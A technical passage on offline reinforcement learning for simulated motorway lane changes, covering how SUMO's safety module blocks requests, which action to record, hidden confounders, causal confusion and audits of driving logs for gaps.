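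Simulated drivers also help the agent. In every mode except 768 and its variants, SUMO treats a requested lane change as urgent, and both the agent and the surrounding cars adjust their speeds to allow it. A policy can learn from such data that requesting a lane change tends to open a gap. Real drivers don't receive TraCI requests, and some of them close the gap when they see an indicator. The July study varied the drivers' cooperativeness between 0 and 1, with the lowest value for the fastest group, but even an uncooperative driver in SUMO brakes in time for a car that has moved in.

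On a three-lane road, two drivers in the outer lanes may move into the middle lane at the same moment, each unaware of the other. This familiar hazard is absent from the data because SUMO processes lane changes one at a time within each time step, starting with the vehicle furthest ahead. The gap check for the second car therefore uses the first car's new position.

### Other simulators

The simulator highway-env applies its safety rules only to the background traffic. Those cars choose their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that weighs the desired speed against the gap ahead. They change lanes according to MOBIL, which forbids a change that would force the car behind in the new lane to brake too hard. In the standard set-up, the learning agent's lane changes skip this check, so exploratory driving in highway-env produces the crashes that SUMO's default settings prevent.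 Each crash ends the episode and lowers the reward.

Flow, a framework for reinforcement learning in traffic, can run on top of SUMO and uses the same speed and lane-change modes. A dataset from Flow can have the same empty region as the 2019 logs or a smaller one, depending on the modes the dataset's creators chose.

CARLA is a three-dimensional simulator with a physics engine, so its vehicles can hit each other and a sensor can record the impact. Its autopilot brakes when it predicts that the car's path will meet another vehicle, and it stops at red lights. Users can set the autopilot to ignore a chosen percentage of vehicles or traffic lights. With these percentages at zero, a log of its driving will contain few collisions, even though the simulator allows them.

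## Which action to record when the safety module intervenes

A blocked lane change involves two actions, the one the controller requested and the one the car executed. An ordinary replay buffer stores only one action per step, so the programmer has to pick one. The choice affects what Q-learning estimates for dangerous requests. It matters more for a fixed log than for a program that keeps driving, because nobody can recover a discarded request.

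### How modules change actions

The survey and benchmark *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts safety modules by what they do with an unsafe action.

- Replacement substitutes an action that depends only on the state, whatever the policy asked for. The substitute can be a fixed fallback or a random draw from the safe actions.
- Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. This requires a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist for a discrete choice such as left, right or keep.
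- Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so the proposed and executed actions always match.

SUMO uses both replacement and projection. When a requested lane change is unsafe, it replaces the request with a fixed fallback, which is to keep the lane. It projects speed requests onto the safe range, so if an outside program requests 20 m/s where the safe speed is 15.9 m/s, the car drives at 15.9 m/s. A program could use masking by running the gap check first and offering the policy only the lane changes that pass.

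Each method also skews the mix of actions in the log. A fixed fallback adds many "keep lane" steps, and projection adds many actions at the limit of what the module allows.

### Four possible records

In this section, a_p is the proposed action, a_e is the executed action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state and c is a penalty that the designer chooses. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record a step in which the module intervened.

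| Record | Stored transition |
|---|---|
| Proposed | (s, a_p, r, s′) |
| Proposed with penalty | (s, a_p, r − c, s′) |
| Executed | (s, a_e, r, s′) |
| Both | (s, a_p, r − c, s′) and (s, a_e, r, s′) |

The recorded next state is always the one that actually followed. If the module did not intervene, the two actions are the same, so every recording method gives the same record.

Researchers have not settled on one way to record interventions. Of the twenty earlier general-purpose methods that Krasowski and colleagues list, eight use the proposed action, six add a penalty and two use the executed action. The other four fit none of these categories or have no entry.

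### One blocked lane change

A car has a desired speed of 24 m/s but is stuck behind another at 18 m/s. The left lane is free ahead, but a car 5 m behind in that lane is travelling at 24 m/s. Subtracting the minimum gap of 2 m leaves 3 m, and SUMO requires 38.6 m. The controller selects a move to the left, but the module keeps the car in its lane.

The reward function from the 2019 studies gives 1 − 6/24 = 0.75 for the speed and subtracts 0.01 for a lane change. If the proposed action is recorded, the dangerous lane-change request therefore gets a reward of 0.74. If the executed action is recorded instead, the step becomes "keep lane" with a reward of 0.75, and the request does not appear in the data.

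We can turn these rewards into action values by assuming a discount factor of 0.9 and a car that is stuck at 18 m/s unless it changes lanes. Keeping the lane is then worth 0.75 / (1 − 0.9) = 7.5. A successful lane change is worth 0.74 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.74, because the car earns 1 per step afterward. The penalty in the table is 1.

| Record | Estimated value of asking to move left | Estimated value of keeping the lane |
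|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 7.49 | 7.5 |
| Proposed with penalty | 6.49 | 7.5 |
| Executed | No data, possibly near 9.74 | 7.5 |
| Both | 6.49 | 7.5 |

The value of 7.49 is correct as long as the module stays on, because a blocked request incurs a 0.01 penalty and changes nothing else. But a difference of 0.01 is far smaller than a neural network's usual error, so the policy's choice between the two actions is close to arbitrary.

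Even a perfectly trained policy would often make the request. Some requests succeed even though they look identical in the log to blocked ones, because the gap check can depend on a car beyond sensor range and because SUMO may carry out a request a second after first blocking it. If a share q of such requests succeeds, the expected value of making the request is 7.49 + 2.25q. This exceeds 7.5, the value of not making it, once q passes 0.44%, or about one request in 225. With the module on, the best policy is therefore to make the request almost all the time and rely on the module to block unsafe ones. With a penalty of 1 for each blocked request, making the request is better only if more than 31% succeed.

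Suppose someone switches the module off. A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react will close 9 m before braking, so the lane change ends in a collision. If the collision ends the episode, requesting the lane change is worth 0.74. The estimate of 7.49 was the value of staying in the lane, but it was recorded as the value of requesting a lane change.

Recording the executed action causes a different problem. The data include the lane changes that succeeded but not the ones the module blocked, so the network learns about moving left only from gaps that were large enough. If it applies the resulting value of 9.74 to the small gap, the policy will choose to move left, and the car will do so if the module is off.

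This also causes errors while the module is on. The learning target uses the highest value in the next state, so a step that leads into this situation gets a target of 0.75 + 0.9 × 9.74 = 9.52, when the true value is 7.5. Being stuck behind a slow car then gets almost as high a value as driving freely, so the policy learns little about avoiding it.

The penalty gives a clear preference for keeping the lane, with or without the module. However, it estimates whether the module would block a move, not whether the move would cause harm. The policy would learn to avoid a harmless move that the module blocked, and would learn nothing from the penalty about a dangerous move that the module allowed.

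It is hard to tell which action the 2019 studies recorded. Huegle and colleagues describe the 0.01 as a penalty for choosing a lane change, which suggests that they recorded the proposed action. They also write that the data-collecting agent changed lanes "whenever possible". If this means that it requested a lane change only when the safety module would allow it, the log contains no blocked requests, and the policy's value for a dangerous request is a guess, as it is when the log records the executed action.

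### The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues compared the records on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady while it flies in a vertical plane. They tested two versions of PPO and three off-policy algorithms (TD3, SAC and DQN), with ten training runs each. DQN is the form of Q-learning that the 2019 lane-change studies built on.

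Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions during training on the quadrotor, averaged over all five algorithms. This was true for both replacement and projection, and a constant penalty was enough. Recording the executed action or using the combined record helped only with projection and worsened results with replacement.

The results for the finished quadrotor policies suggest that much of this pattern comes from PPO. Each cell below gives the mean reward (closer to zero is better) and the share of steps in which the module intervened, averaged separately over the two versions of PPO and the three off-policy algorithms. Replacement here means a random safe action.

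| Module and algorithms | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, PPO | −0.26 / 13% | −0.20 / 5% | −0.43 / 84% | −0.37 / 37% |
| Replacement, off-policy | −0.13 / 6% | −0.14 / 6% | −0.13 / 4% | −0.15 / 4% |
| Projection, PPO | −0.33 / 47% | −0.29 / 23% | −0.44 / 71% | −0.37 / 37% |
| Projection, off-policy | −0.18 / 30% | −0.15 / 25% | −0.15 / 26% | −0.15 / 26% |

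PPO does badly with the executed action because it assumes that its own policy chose every action in the data. The pendulum results are consistent with this. With projection, the continuous version of PPO averaged −1.14 and needed the module in 76% of steps when the executed action was recorded, compared with −0.06 and 0% of steps when the proposed action was recorded. Off-policy algorithms don't make this assumption. With replacement, the choice of action to record hardly affected their results. With projection, they did slightly better with any of the alternatives than with the plain proposed action.

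SUMO's module is closer to a variant with a fixed fallback action. Krasowski and colleagues tested that variant only with the proposed action recorded, with and without a penalty. On the quadrotor, the penalty cut SAC's interventions from 17% to 4% and raised its reward from −0.21 to −0.17. For the discrete version of PPO, interventions fell from 41% to 1%. For TD3, the module intervened in 5% of steps with or without the penalty, but the reward improved from −0.26 to −0.20. These results are the benchmark's best evidence for adding a penalty to a lane-change log, though flying a quadrotor is very different from driving.

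Neither task has traffic. The goal is to stay near a resting point that is also safe, so avoiding the module and doing the task well mostly require the same actions. On a motorway these aims often conflict, because a driver who wants to overtake has to use gaps near the limit. The benchmark's module also has a mathematical guarantee for a known system with bounded disturbances, whereas SUMO's gap check relies on other drivers reacting as SUMO's simulated drivers do.

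The larger problem is that every algorithm in the benchmark kept collecting experience, which an offline learner with a fixed log cannot do. The good results that off-policy algorithms achieved when the executed action was recorded may therefore not carry over to offline learning. Krasowski and colleagues leave advice on offline learning to future research.

### Penalties for predicted near misses

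An early driving study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019), did more than penalise the actions its safety module blocked. It used a form of Q-learning to train a policy on a simulated three-lane highway with up to six vehicles around the car. The policy chose among eight actions, including braking, accelerating and changing lanes.

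A hand-written rule required a minimum gap that grew with the closing speed. When the policy proposed an action that broke this rule, the program stored that action in a separate "collision buffer" with a large negative reward and no next state. It then executed a safe action (hard braking, braking or holding speed, depending on the time to collision) and stored the executed step in the ordinary buffer, which makes this a version of the combined record.

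Leaving out the next state removes all future value, just as when a crash ends the episode. In the lane-change example, the request would then be valued 7.5 below keeping the lane even with a reward of zero, whereas the penalised request in the table is about 1 below.

Baheri and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to predict the traffic several steps ahead. If a predicted state broke the gap rule, the program also stored the current action in the collision buffer. Half of the examples in each training batch came from this buffer, however rare dangerous situations were on the road.

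In 3,000 test runs, the policy with the prediction module had clearly fewer collisions than one with only the hand-written rule. Collisions still occurred and became more frequent with more traffic. The comparison shows that looking ahead helps, but not which action is best to record, because both policies learned from blocked requests with a negative reward.

The near-miss idea suits a fixed log well because the log already contains what happened next, so no predictor is needed. The threshold would have to be stricter than SUMO's. At 24 m/s, for example, it could be the 36 m that a slower-reacting human driver needs, instead of SUMO's 12 m. A researcher could then give a negative reward to every logged lane change with a gap between 12 m and 36 m, which would account for some of the danger that SUMO's quick-reacting drivers hid. These penalties would still be based on a chosen threshold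 rather than on observed crashes.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent sources differ on whether to record the executed action or the proposed one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the executed action, because value estimates otherwise credit outcomes to actions that never took place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can instead learn from its proposed actions, with the module treated as part of the environment, and still reach the best performance that safe driving permits. This holds if the same module stays in place after training.

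Data that records the proposed action can be used to estimate what happens when the policy proposes an action with a particular safety module in place, while data that records the executed action can be used to estimate what happens when the car takes an action. A team can defend recording the proposed action if it will keep the module unchanged, but if it might change the module, it needs to know what the car did.

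Both records have technical weaknesses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) describes "action aliasing", in which a safety module turns many unsafe requests into the same safe action. These requests all lead to the same next state and reward, so the learner can't tell a slightly unsafe request from a very unsafe one. In the lane-change case, a boxed-in car stays where it is whether the policy requests left, right or neither, and only the penalty of 0.01 distinguishes the three.

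A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the module's correction. Markgraf and colleagues tested such penalties on four tasks and found that they usually helped. For A2C, an algorithm that learns from its current policy, the exception was a navigation task in which the best route passes close to obstacles, where the penalties slightly lowered performance. Overtaking in dense traffic is more like this task than like balancing a pendulum, so penalties may also lower performance there.

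*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, 4 of 10 training runs never learned when the proposed action was recorded without a penalty. In one of these runs, the safety module turned 55% of the possible actions into a single action, and the estimated values became almost identical across the whole range of actions. With a small penalty, all four runs learned, but with a larger one, one of them learned only partly.

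Kushwaha and Biron then kept the penalty but trained the value estimates on executed actions. The results matched the earlier ones on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, a version of CartPole, one of five runs failed to learn and broke a safety limit in 92% of its test episodes. One failed run is weak evidence against recording executed actions, but the concern is still sound because the policy uses value estimates for proposed actions, including ones on which the network never trained.

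Not every method penalizes interventions. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy learns from proposed actions with no safety term in its reward, and adapts to interventions only through their effect on the task. However, it trains on fresh experience, which a fixed log cannot supply.

Other recent methods keep both the proposed and the executed action. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy learns from the proposed action with a penalty for deviating from the safe one, while a separate model of the system's physics learns from the executed action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), every buffer entry holds both actions, and training pulls the policy towards the safe one.

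Recording both the proposed and the executed action is also sensible for a driving log, because researchers can later construct all four records and compare them on the same data, or change the penalty without driving again. For a first attempt at lane changes, using the proposed action with a modest penalty has the most support, but the evidence comes from learners that could keep collecting data.

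### What the log should hold

Besides the state, reward and next state, each step needs the following fields. The examples come from the blocked lane change above.

| Field | Example | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Move left | Preserves the dangerous request |
| Executed action | Keep lane | Gives the true cause of the next state; the time of execution reveals delayed lane changes |
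| Intervention flag | Yes | Separates blocked requests from voluntary lane keeping and lets a researcher count them |
| Reason | Gap to the car behind too small | Distinguishes a dangerous gap from a missing lane or an overlap |
| Margin to the threshold | −35.6 m | Shows how far the request was from acceptable; steps without an intervention need it too |
| Module version and settings | SUMO version, lane-change mode 512, headway 0.5 s, minimum gap 2 m, braking rate 4.5 m/s² | Defines what "unsafe" meant when the car drove |

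The safety margin is usually easy to record. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a typical safety filter already computes it as a number, and most filters then reduce it to a yes-or-no decision. For lane changes, the margin also provides the measure of distance that discrete actions lack, so a designer can penalise a request that misses the required gap by 35 m more heavily than one that misses it by 1 m.

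## Checking the log for the controller's blind spots

Even a log with all of these fields covers only the driving that the controller and the safety module could produce. The formal name for that range is the support of the data. Let d(s) be how often the data-collecting process visits state s, and β(a | s) the probability that it takes action a there. Levine and colleagues treat a log as a sample whose states come from d and whose actions come from β. The support is then the set

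{(s, a) : d(s) · β(a | s) > 0}

If the log records executed actions, β describes the controller and the safety module together. If it records proposed actions, β describes the controller alone, so its support can include a request to cut in even though the car never carries out the manoeuvre.

Distances and speeds are continuous, so no exact state comes up twice, and a check of the log has to look for similar states instead. A finite log can also miss situations that the process that generated it could produce. If a situation arises once in a million steps, a log of 500,000 steps has about a 61% chance of not containing it. There is also no general test for whether a log is good enough. In 2020, Levine and colleagues knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

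### Four kinds of gap

The simplest blind spot is an action that the rules never choose in a state that the log contains, such as a lane change into a small gap. The controller's own rules can also exclude harmless actions. If it never overtakes on the right, the log contains no such manoeuvre, even when there was plenty of room.

Other states are missing from the log because the controller's earlier choices always avoid them. For example, a controller that leaves every ending lane 200 metres early never waits at the end of one to merge, so the learner has no data on any action there.

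The log has no examples of recovering from dangers that the controller always avoided. A careful controller does not end up too close to a slower car at high speed, so it never has to get out of that position. The learned policy may well have to, because its own mistakes lead there. Levine and colleagues illustrate the effect with a policy that is trained to copy optimal actions and errs with probability ε on states like those in the log. The best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over H decisions grows with H²ε, but only with Hε if the policy can also train on the states it reaches itself. With a 1% error rate and ten decisions, H²ε is 1 and Hε is 0.1. The bound grows faster without that extra training because one mistake can put the car in an unfamiliar state, where more mistakes follow.

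The last kind of gap occurs when the log records the state and the action but omits information that the controller or the safety module used to make the decision. Counting states and actions cannot reveal this gap.

### When the reason for an action is missing

Statisticians call such missing information a hidden or unmeasured confounder if it influences both the action and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that the association between actions and rewards in the log then differs from the effect of taking the action.

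Suppose a rule-based controller can read from the simulator whether the car ahead in the left lane is about to brake hard, and moves left only when it isn't. The log contains distances and speeds but not this signal. In the earlier lane-change example, the log would then contain only successful moves left, worth 9.74, compared with 7.5 for staying behind the slow car. If the car ahead brakes hard in 30% of the situations that look the same in the log, and moving in behind it then causes a crash worth 0.74, the real value of moving left is 0.7 × 9.74 + 0.3 × 0.74 = 7.04. The learned policy would move left even though staying is better, and would do the same if the log were ten times as long.

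If the controller had ignored the signal and moved left at random with the safety module off, the log would have contained crashes in the right proportion, and Q-learning would arrive at 7.04. With a module that blocks the move in the bad 30%, the problem returns if the log records executed actions, because blocking makes those actions non-random even though the requests are random. Recording the random requests as proposed actions avoids this, as long as the same module stays on.

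*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example from drone recordings of motorways. The human driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone does not record. In a simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1, and the right action depends on whether the tail light agrees with the recorded positions and speeds. The driver always chooses correctly and gets a reward of 1. Without the tail light, the driver's choices look like coin tosses, and a learner that copies their frequencies perfectly gets an average reward of 0.5. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a driver reacts to car horns but the dataset holds only images.

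More data of the same kind does not fix this. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that even the best off-policy methods perform worse when key factors are hidden, and that adding good offline data does not help. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) points out that no one can verify from the log alone that it records every relevant factor.

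A hand-written controller is easier to check than a human driver because its source code is available. An engineer can list every variable that the controller and the safety module read and compare the list with the logged state. The list should include the controller's memory, such as a timer that forbids a second lane change within ten seconds. The engineer then checks whether each variable missing from the log also affects what happens next. If it doesn't, the omission is harmless. In Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim's example, copying would work if the tail light influenced the driver but not the outcome.

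The 2019 studies mostly pass this check. In the September study, trucks brake half as hard as cars, and the state has no field for braking. On the Fast Lanes road, though, the network can tell trucks from cars because the state includes each vehicle's length, and trucks are at least 9.5 metres long while cars are at most 5. In the July study, all cars have the same length, and the state has no field for how cooperative a driver is, which can affect whether a gap opens. In both studies, the state omits vehicles beyond the 80-metre sensor range.

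### Learning the wrong reason

Causal confusion is a related fault in which the learner relies on something that merely accompanies an action, even though the real reason for the action may well be in the log. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained to copy the driver from images of the road and the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions very well but fails on the road, because the light stays off until someone brakes.

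De Haan and colleagues also point to earlier results from driving in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it drove only about half as far and had 6.49 collisions compared with 3.38. The collision figures have wide margins (±5.72 and ±2.55), so the contrast between good prediction and poor driving is more convincing than the exact numbers.

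The two faults can have the same cause. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a hazard on the road that causes both the braking and the brake light. If the hazard is missing from the log, the light is the best remaining predictor of braking. Some researchers attribute causal confusion to distribution shift instead. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions that view but describes the problem as unsolved, whether it is called causal confusion or distribution shift. One of its examples is a policy that receives the car's speed as input and learns to keep a stopped car stopped.

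Q-learning is less prone to causal confusion because it estimates rewards instead of copying actions. However, many offline methods keep the policy close to the logged behaviour, and those that have to model this behaviour can rely on features that correlate with the logged actions but did not cause them. This was unlikely with the 2019 logs, since the collector moved at random and the state did not include its previous action.

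### Evidence from CARLA

The rule-based controllers that produce training data in the CARLA simulator rely much more on information hidden from the learner. *PlanRL* (2026) describes how CARLA's Autopilot and similar programs plan with the simulator's exact map and the true state of surrounding traffic. The learner usually gets only camera images and other sensor data.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, measured how a learner's driving is affected when the controller that produced its training data has information the learner lacks. They started from PDM-Lite, a rule-based CARLA driver that reacts to road users hidden from the learner's sensors and has access to every road user's exact speed. They made a second version by removing vehicles and pedestrians outside the learner's camera view from PDM-Lite's inputs and limiting it to traffic lights visible to the camera. They then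 trained the same network on data from each version, with the amount of driving and the road coverage held equal. On a benchmark of routes about two kilometres long, the learner's driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, was 22.5 with data from the original version and 34.1 with data from the restricted one. On a benchmark of short routes, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The two rule-based drivers themselves had nearly identical scores.

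This is good evidence that one controller can drive as well as another and still produce much worse training data. But it doesn't isolate the effect of hidden information, because the modified controller also slowed down at night and in heavy rain and left more room at junctions. Part of the gain may come from this more cautious driving. The learner was an imitator, and a Q-learner might gain more or less.

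In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) compared two learned policies at a blind corner, one with access to the simulator's state and one with only camera views. When no car was hidden behind the corner, the first policy accelerated, while the camera policy stayed as cautious as when a car was there. A log of the first policy's driving would therefore contain many fast approaches to blind corners, all without consequences.

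Outside driving, *RAIL* (2026) repeated experiments with four imitation methods after giving the learner and teacher the same information. All four then equalled or came close to their teachers. A team that writes its own controller can achieve something similar in three ways: add the missing variable to the log and the policy's input, restrict the controller to information the policy will have, or make the controller's choices random.

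### Fixed rules and random choices

A deterministic controller always takes the same action in the same state, so if three actions are available, two have zero probability in each state. The learner can compare actions only by comparing states on either side of a rule's threshold. If the controller overtakes when the left lane is at least 2 m/s faster, the log contains lane changes at 2.1 m/s and none at 1.9 m/s. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a collection of datasets for offline learning, warns that such narrow data can make value estimates diverge and names hand-crafted controllers as one source.

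Choosing actions at random fills in those missing from the log, except any that the safety module blocks. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that equal probabilities are the best choice for someone who must fix the logging policy in advance and knows nothing about the environment. Its worst-case estimate of the data required contains a factor for each decision, equal to one divided by the probability of the least likely action. With three equally likely actions, the factor is 3. If the controller follows its rules 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two actions, the factor is 10. For a deterministic controller, it is infinite. Engineers know enough about motorways to do better than this worst case, but the comparison shows why the random collector of 2019 was a sensible choice.

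### Single steps and whole sequences

A log can contain many examples of each action but still lack the sequences needed for longer manoeuvres. If a collector chooses among three actions with equal probability, a log of 500,000 transitions holds about 167,000 examples of each. But a manoeuvre such as dropping back, crossing two lanes and passing a group of cars may take ten decisions, or twenty seconds. Any particular sequence of ten has a probability of 1/3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. The log contains only 50,000 separate ten-step windows, so there is about a 43% chance that none of them contains that sequence. If we count overlapping windows too, the sequence appears about 8.5 times on average, but across all traffic situations. If it matters in only one situation in a thousand, the expected number of useful examples is below 0.01.

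Only one of these 59,049 sequences is "keep lane" ten times in a row, so a collector of this kind almost never stays in its lane for twenty seconds, even though most motorway driving is lane keeping.

Q-learning can learn a sequence that never appears whole in the log. If one part of the log leads from A to B and another from B to C, the learner can find the way from A to C, which Fu and colleagues call stitching. The 2019 policies probably learned to use the fast lane this way. Stitching works when the intermediate states appear in the log often enough for other reasons, but not when the rare sequence is the only way to reach them.

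Xiao and colleagues base their worst case on a combination lock problem. In a simple version, one of three actions leads to the next state and the other two lead back to the start. Choosing actions at random opens a ten-step lock once in 59,049 attempts on average. More generally, the required number of episodes grows at least as fast as A^min(S−1, H)/ε², where A is the number of actions, S the number of states, H the number of decisions and ε the acceptable shortfall. This exponential growth remains even with a good logging policy, but a simulator that can start in any chosen state removes it. With such a simulator, trying all three actions in each of the lock's ten states takes 30 trials.

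In traffic, unlike with a combination lock, many different sequences of actions lead to roughly the same place. The lock is a better model for a car that is boxed in or already in danger, where a wrong move can leave it with no way out.

### Did the 2019 collector ever choose to keep its lane?

The calculation above assumes that "keep lane" was one of three random options, but the 2019 studies don't make clear whether it was. Huegle and colleagues write that the agent "performed a random lane change to the left or right whenever possible". Taken literally, this means the car kept its lane only when it could not change lanes.

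If the 2019 collector changed lanes in 20% of its steps, like the driver that changed lanes most often in the group's 2020 follow-up, the car stayed in its lane in about 400,000 steps. That is plenty of data, but if the description of the collector is taken literally, all of it comes from cars that were unable to change lanes. The value of keeping the lane on an open road would then be a guess, because the log would contain no examples of it.

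For a car at its desired speed on an empty road, with a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the lane has a value of 10 and changing lanes has a value of 9.99. A network whose only examples of "keep lane" come from slow traffic could easily estimate its value here at less than 9.99, and the policy would then weave from lane to lane. Each unnecessary lane change is a risk on a real road, but the weaving would hardly show in the published returns, since changing lanes at every decision reduces the reward by only about 1%. If the estimate is too high instead, the error spreads through the learning targets.

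Anyone with the log can check for this blind spot by counting the "keep lane" steps in which SUMO would have allowed a lane change. If there are almost none, the simplest remedy is to collect the data again with "keep lane" as a deliberate option.

### An audit in four steps

The audit begins with a table of how often each action occurs, sorted by gap and closing speed. In the invented example below, a random collector drives the car at 18 m/s, and the road ahead in the left lane is free. Each cell gives the number of executed moves to the left and the number of logged states in that situation.

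| Distance to the car behind in the left lane | Same speed | Closing at 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 0 of 6,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
| 10 to 20 m | 2,700 of 9,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 20 to 40 m | 5,000 of 15,000 | 0 of 5,000 |
| 40 to 80 m | 6,600 of 20,000 | 1,950 of 6,000 |

If a state appears thousands of times in the log, a count of zero for an action means that the action is missing there, while an empty cell would mean that the state itself is missing. Simple counts can reveal such gaps. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a small project, reports that 89% of its data was straight driving and that none of it contained other traffic. The map was recorded for only about 36% of the data, so each map's share is unknown.

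A table doesn't show variation within a cell or in variables it leaves out. For a car closing at 12 m/s, the row for gaps of 40 to 80 metres could contain many lane changes even if all of them had gaps of more than 58 metres. A state with ten surrounding vehicles contains more than thirty numbers, too many to tabulate together.

The next check therefore uses the whole state. For a given state and action, a program finds the nearest logged state in which the car took the same action. To calculate the distance, it divides the difference in each state variable by a scale that the engineer chooses, then takes the square root of the sum of the squares. To choose a threshold for what counts as far away, the engineer can set aside some complete runs and measure how far their states are from those in the remaining runs. Setting aside single steps would make the log look denser than it is, because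 it would still contain the almost identical steps just before and after each one.

The choice of scale strongly affects which logged cases count as similar, and even a close match may have had a different outcome. Suppose that 5 metres and 2 m/s each count as one unit, and the policy selects a move to the left with a car 12 metres behind, closing at 6 m/s. A logged move with the same closing speed but a 41-metre gap is 5.8 units away. A logged move with the same 12-metre gap but no difference in speed is only 3 units away, so it counts as more similar, although it was harmless and the new move is dangerous.

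A third check is to train several networks on the same log, with different starting weights and different random samples of the runs, and compare their estimates. Large disagreement usually means that the data do not determine the answer. Huegle and colleagues trained every design ten times, so they already had the networks for a basic version of this check. The check can fail because networks of the same design can make the same mistake. If their samples contain only successful moves to the left, they may all assign a dangerous one a value of about 9.7. Hidden confounding is worse, because more data brings the networks' estimates closer together around the wrong value.

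The final check runs the trained policy on every state in the log. For each state, the program records the action the policy would choose and how often the log contains that action in similar states. If the log also includes the safety margin for each possible lane change, the program can also count how often the policy would choose a lane change that the safety module would block.

A replay tests the policy only in states that the controller reached. When the policy chooses a different action, the replay still moves to the controller's next state, so it doesn't show where the policy's action would have led. A policy that makes 1% unsupported choices in the replay may make many more when it drives, because each one can take it further from the logged states, and errors then compound as in the H²ε bound. The same distance and disagreement checks can run during a closed-loop test to cover the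 states that the policy itself reaches.

### Filling the gaps in simulation

Random actions are the easiest addition to the log. The engineer lets the controller follow its rules most of the time, replaces some of its choices with random ones, and records the probability of each for later off-policy evaluation. This supplies actions that the rules never choose and breaks the link between actions and hidden information. However, the car drives worse, and useful sequences of actions are rare. If 10% of the choices are random, a particular departure from the rules has a probability of 1/30 at each step, and five in a row have a probability of 1 in 24.3 million. Choosing a whole manoeuvre at random, such as dropping back and passing on the other side, produces useful sequences far more often. Neither method adds dangerous actions to the log while the safety module is on.

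Runs that start in a near-collision state can supply the recoveries missing from the log. An engineer might combine ten gaps, ten closing speeds, three first actions and twenty traffic arrangements to get 6,000 starts. At ten decisions per run, these add 60,000 transitions, or 12% of the size of a 2019 log.

But the engineer has to choose these states, and some may be impossible in real traffic. The outcomes also depend on settings that hardly matter in ordinary driving, such as the maximum braking rate. Suppose a car doing 24 m/s starts 15 metres behind one doing a steady 12 m/s. If it brakes at 4.5 m/s², it would need to close 16 metres before the speeds match, so it crashes. At 9 m/s², it closes only 8 metres and avoids a crash. The log will also contain far more danger than real driving does, which makes it unsuitable for estimating accident rates. Labelling these runs separately lets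 the engineer choose how often the learner samples them.

Turning the module off is the only way to record what the blocked actions lead to. The engineer then has to adjust the collision settings and the reward so that a crash does not look harmless in the data. Many runs will end early, and Mirchevska and colleagues found that too many failures can make the policy overcautious. Many dangerous cut-ins will still succeed because SUMO's surrounding drivers react quickly. Slowing their reactions would make the data more realistic.

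Running the same experiment on public roads would cause real collisions with people who have not agreed to take part. Levine and colleagues name autonomous driving as a field where collecting data by trial is dangerous. De Haan and colleagues similarly point out that researchers may not be able to put human demonstrators into the dangerous situations that a learner gets into. A manufacturer can stage some near misses on a closed track with dummy vehicles, but not the thousands of varied cases that a simulator can produce overnight. Real vehicles can still record every request that their safety module blocks. This record shows how often the policy requests a dangerous action, but not what would have happened if the module had allowed it.

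## Why Q-learning overrates unlogged actions, and how to restrain it

Some actions will be missing from a log even after an engineer has carefully filled its gaps, but Q-learning still needs values for them. Its learning target takes the maximum value over every action available in the next state, including actions the car never carried out there. The network estimates the values of those actions by generalising from the ones it trained on. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

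### One wrong estimate in the learning target

Suppose a car is driving at 80% of its desired speed and keeps its lane, for a reward of 0.8. Two seconds later it is stuck behind a truck at 40% of its desired speed. The gap in the left lane is too small to pass SUMO's gap check, so the car kept its lane in every similar logged state. With a discount factor of 0.95 (earlier examples used 0.9), staying behind the truck forever has a value of 0.4 / (1 − 0.95) = 8.0.

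The network also outputs a value for moving left. It trained on lane changes into larger gaps, which led to faster traffic, and its estimate here is 9.5. The learning target for the earlier step is therefore

y = 0.8 + 0.95 × max(8.0, 9.5) = 9.825

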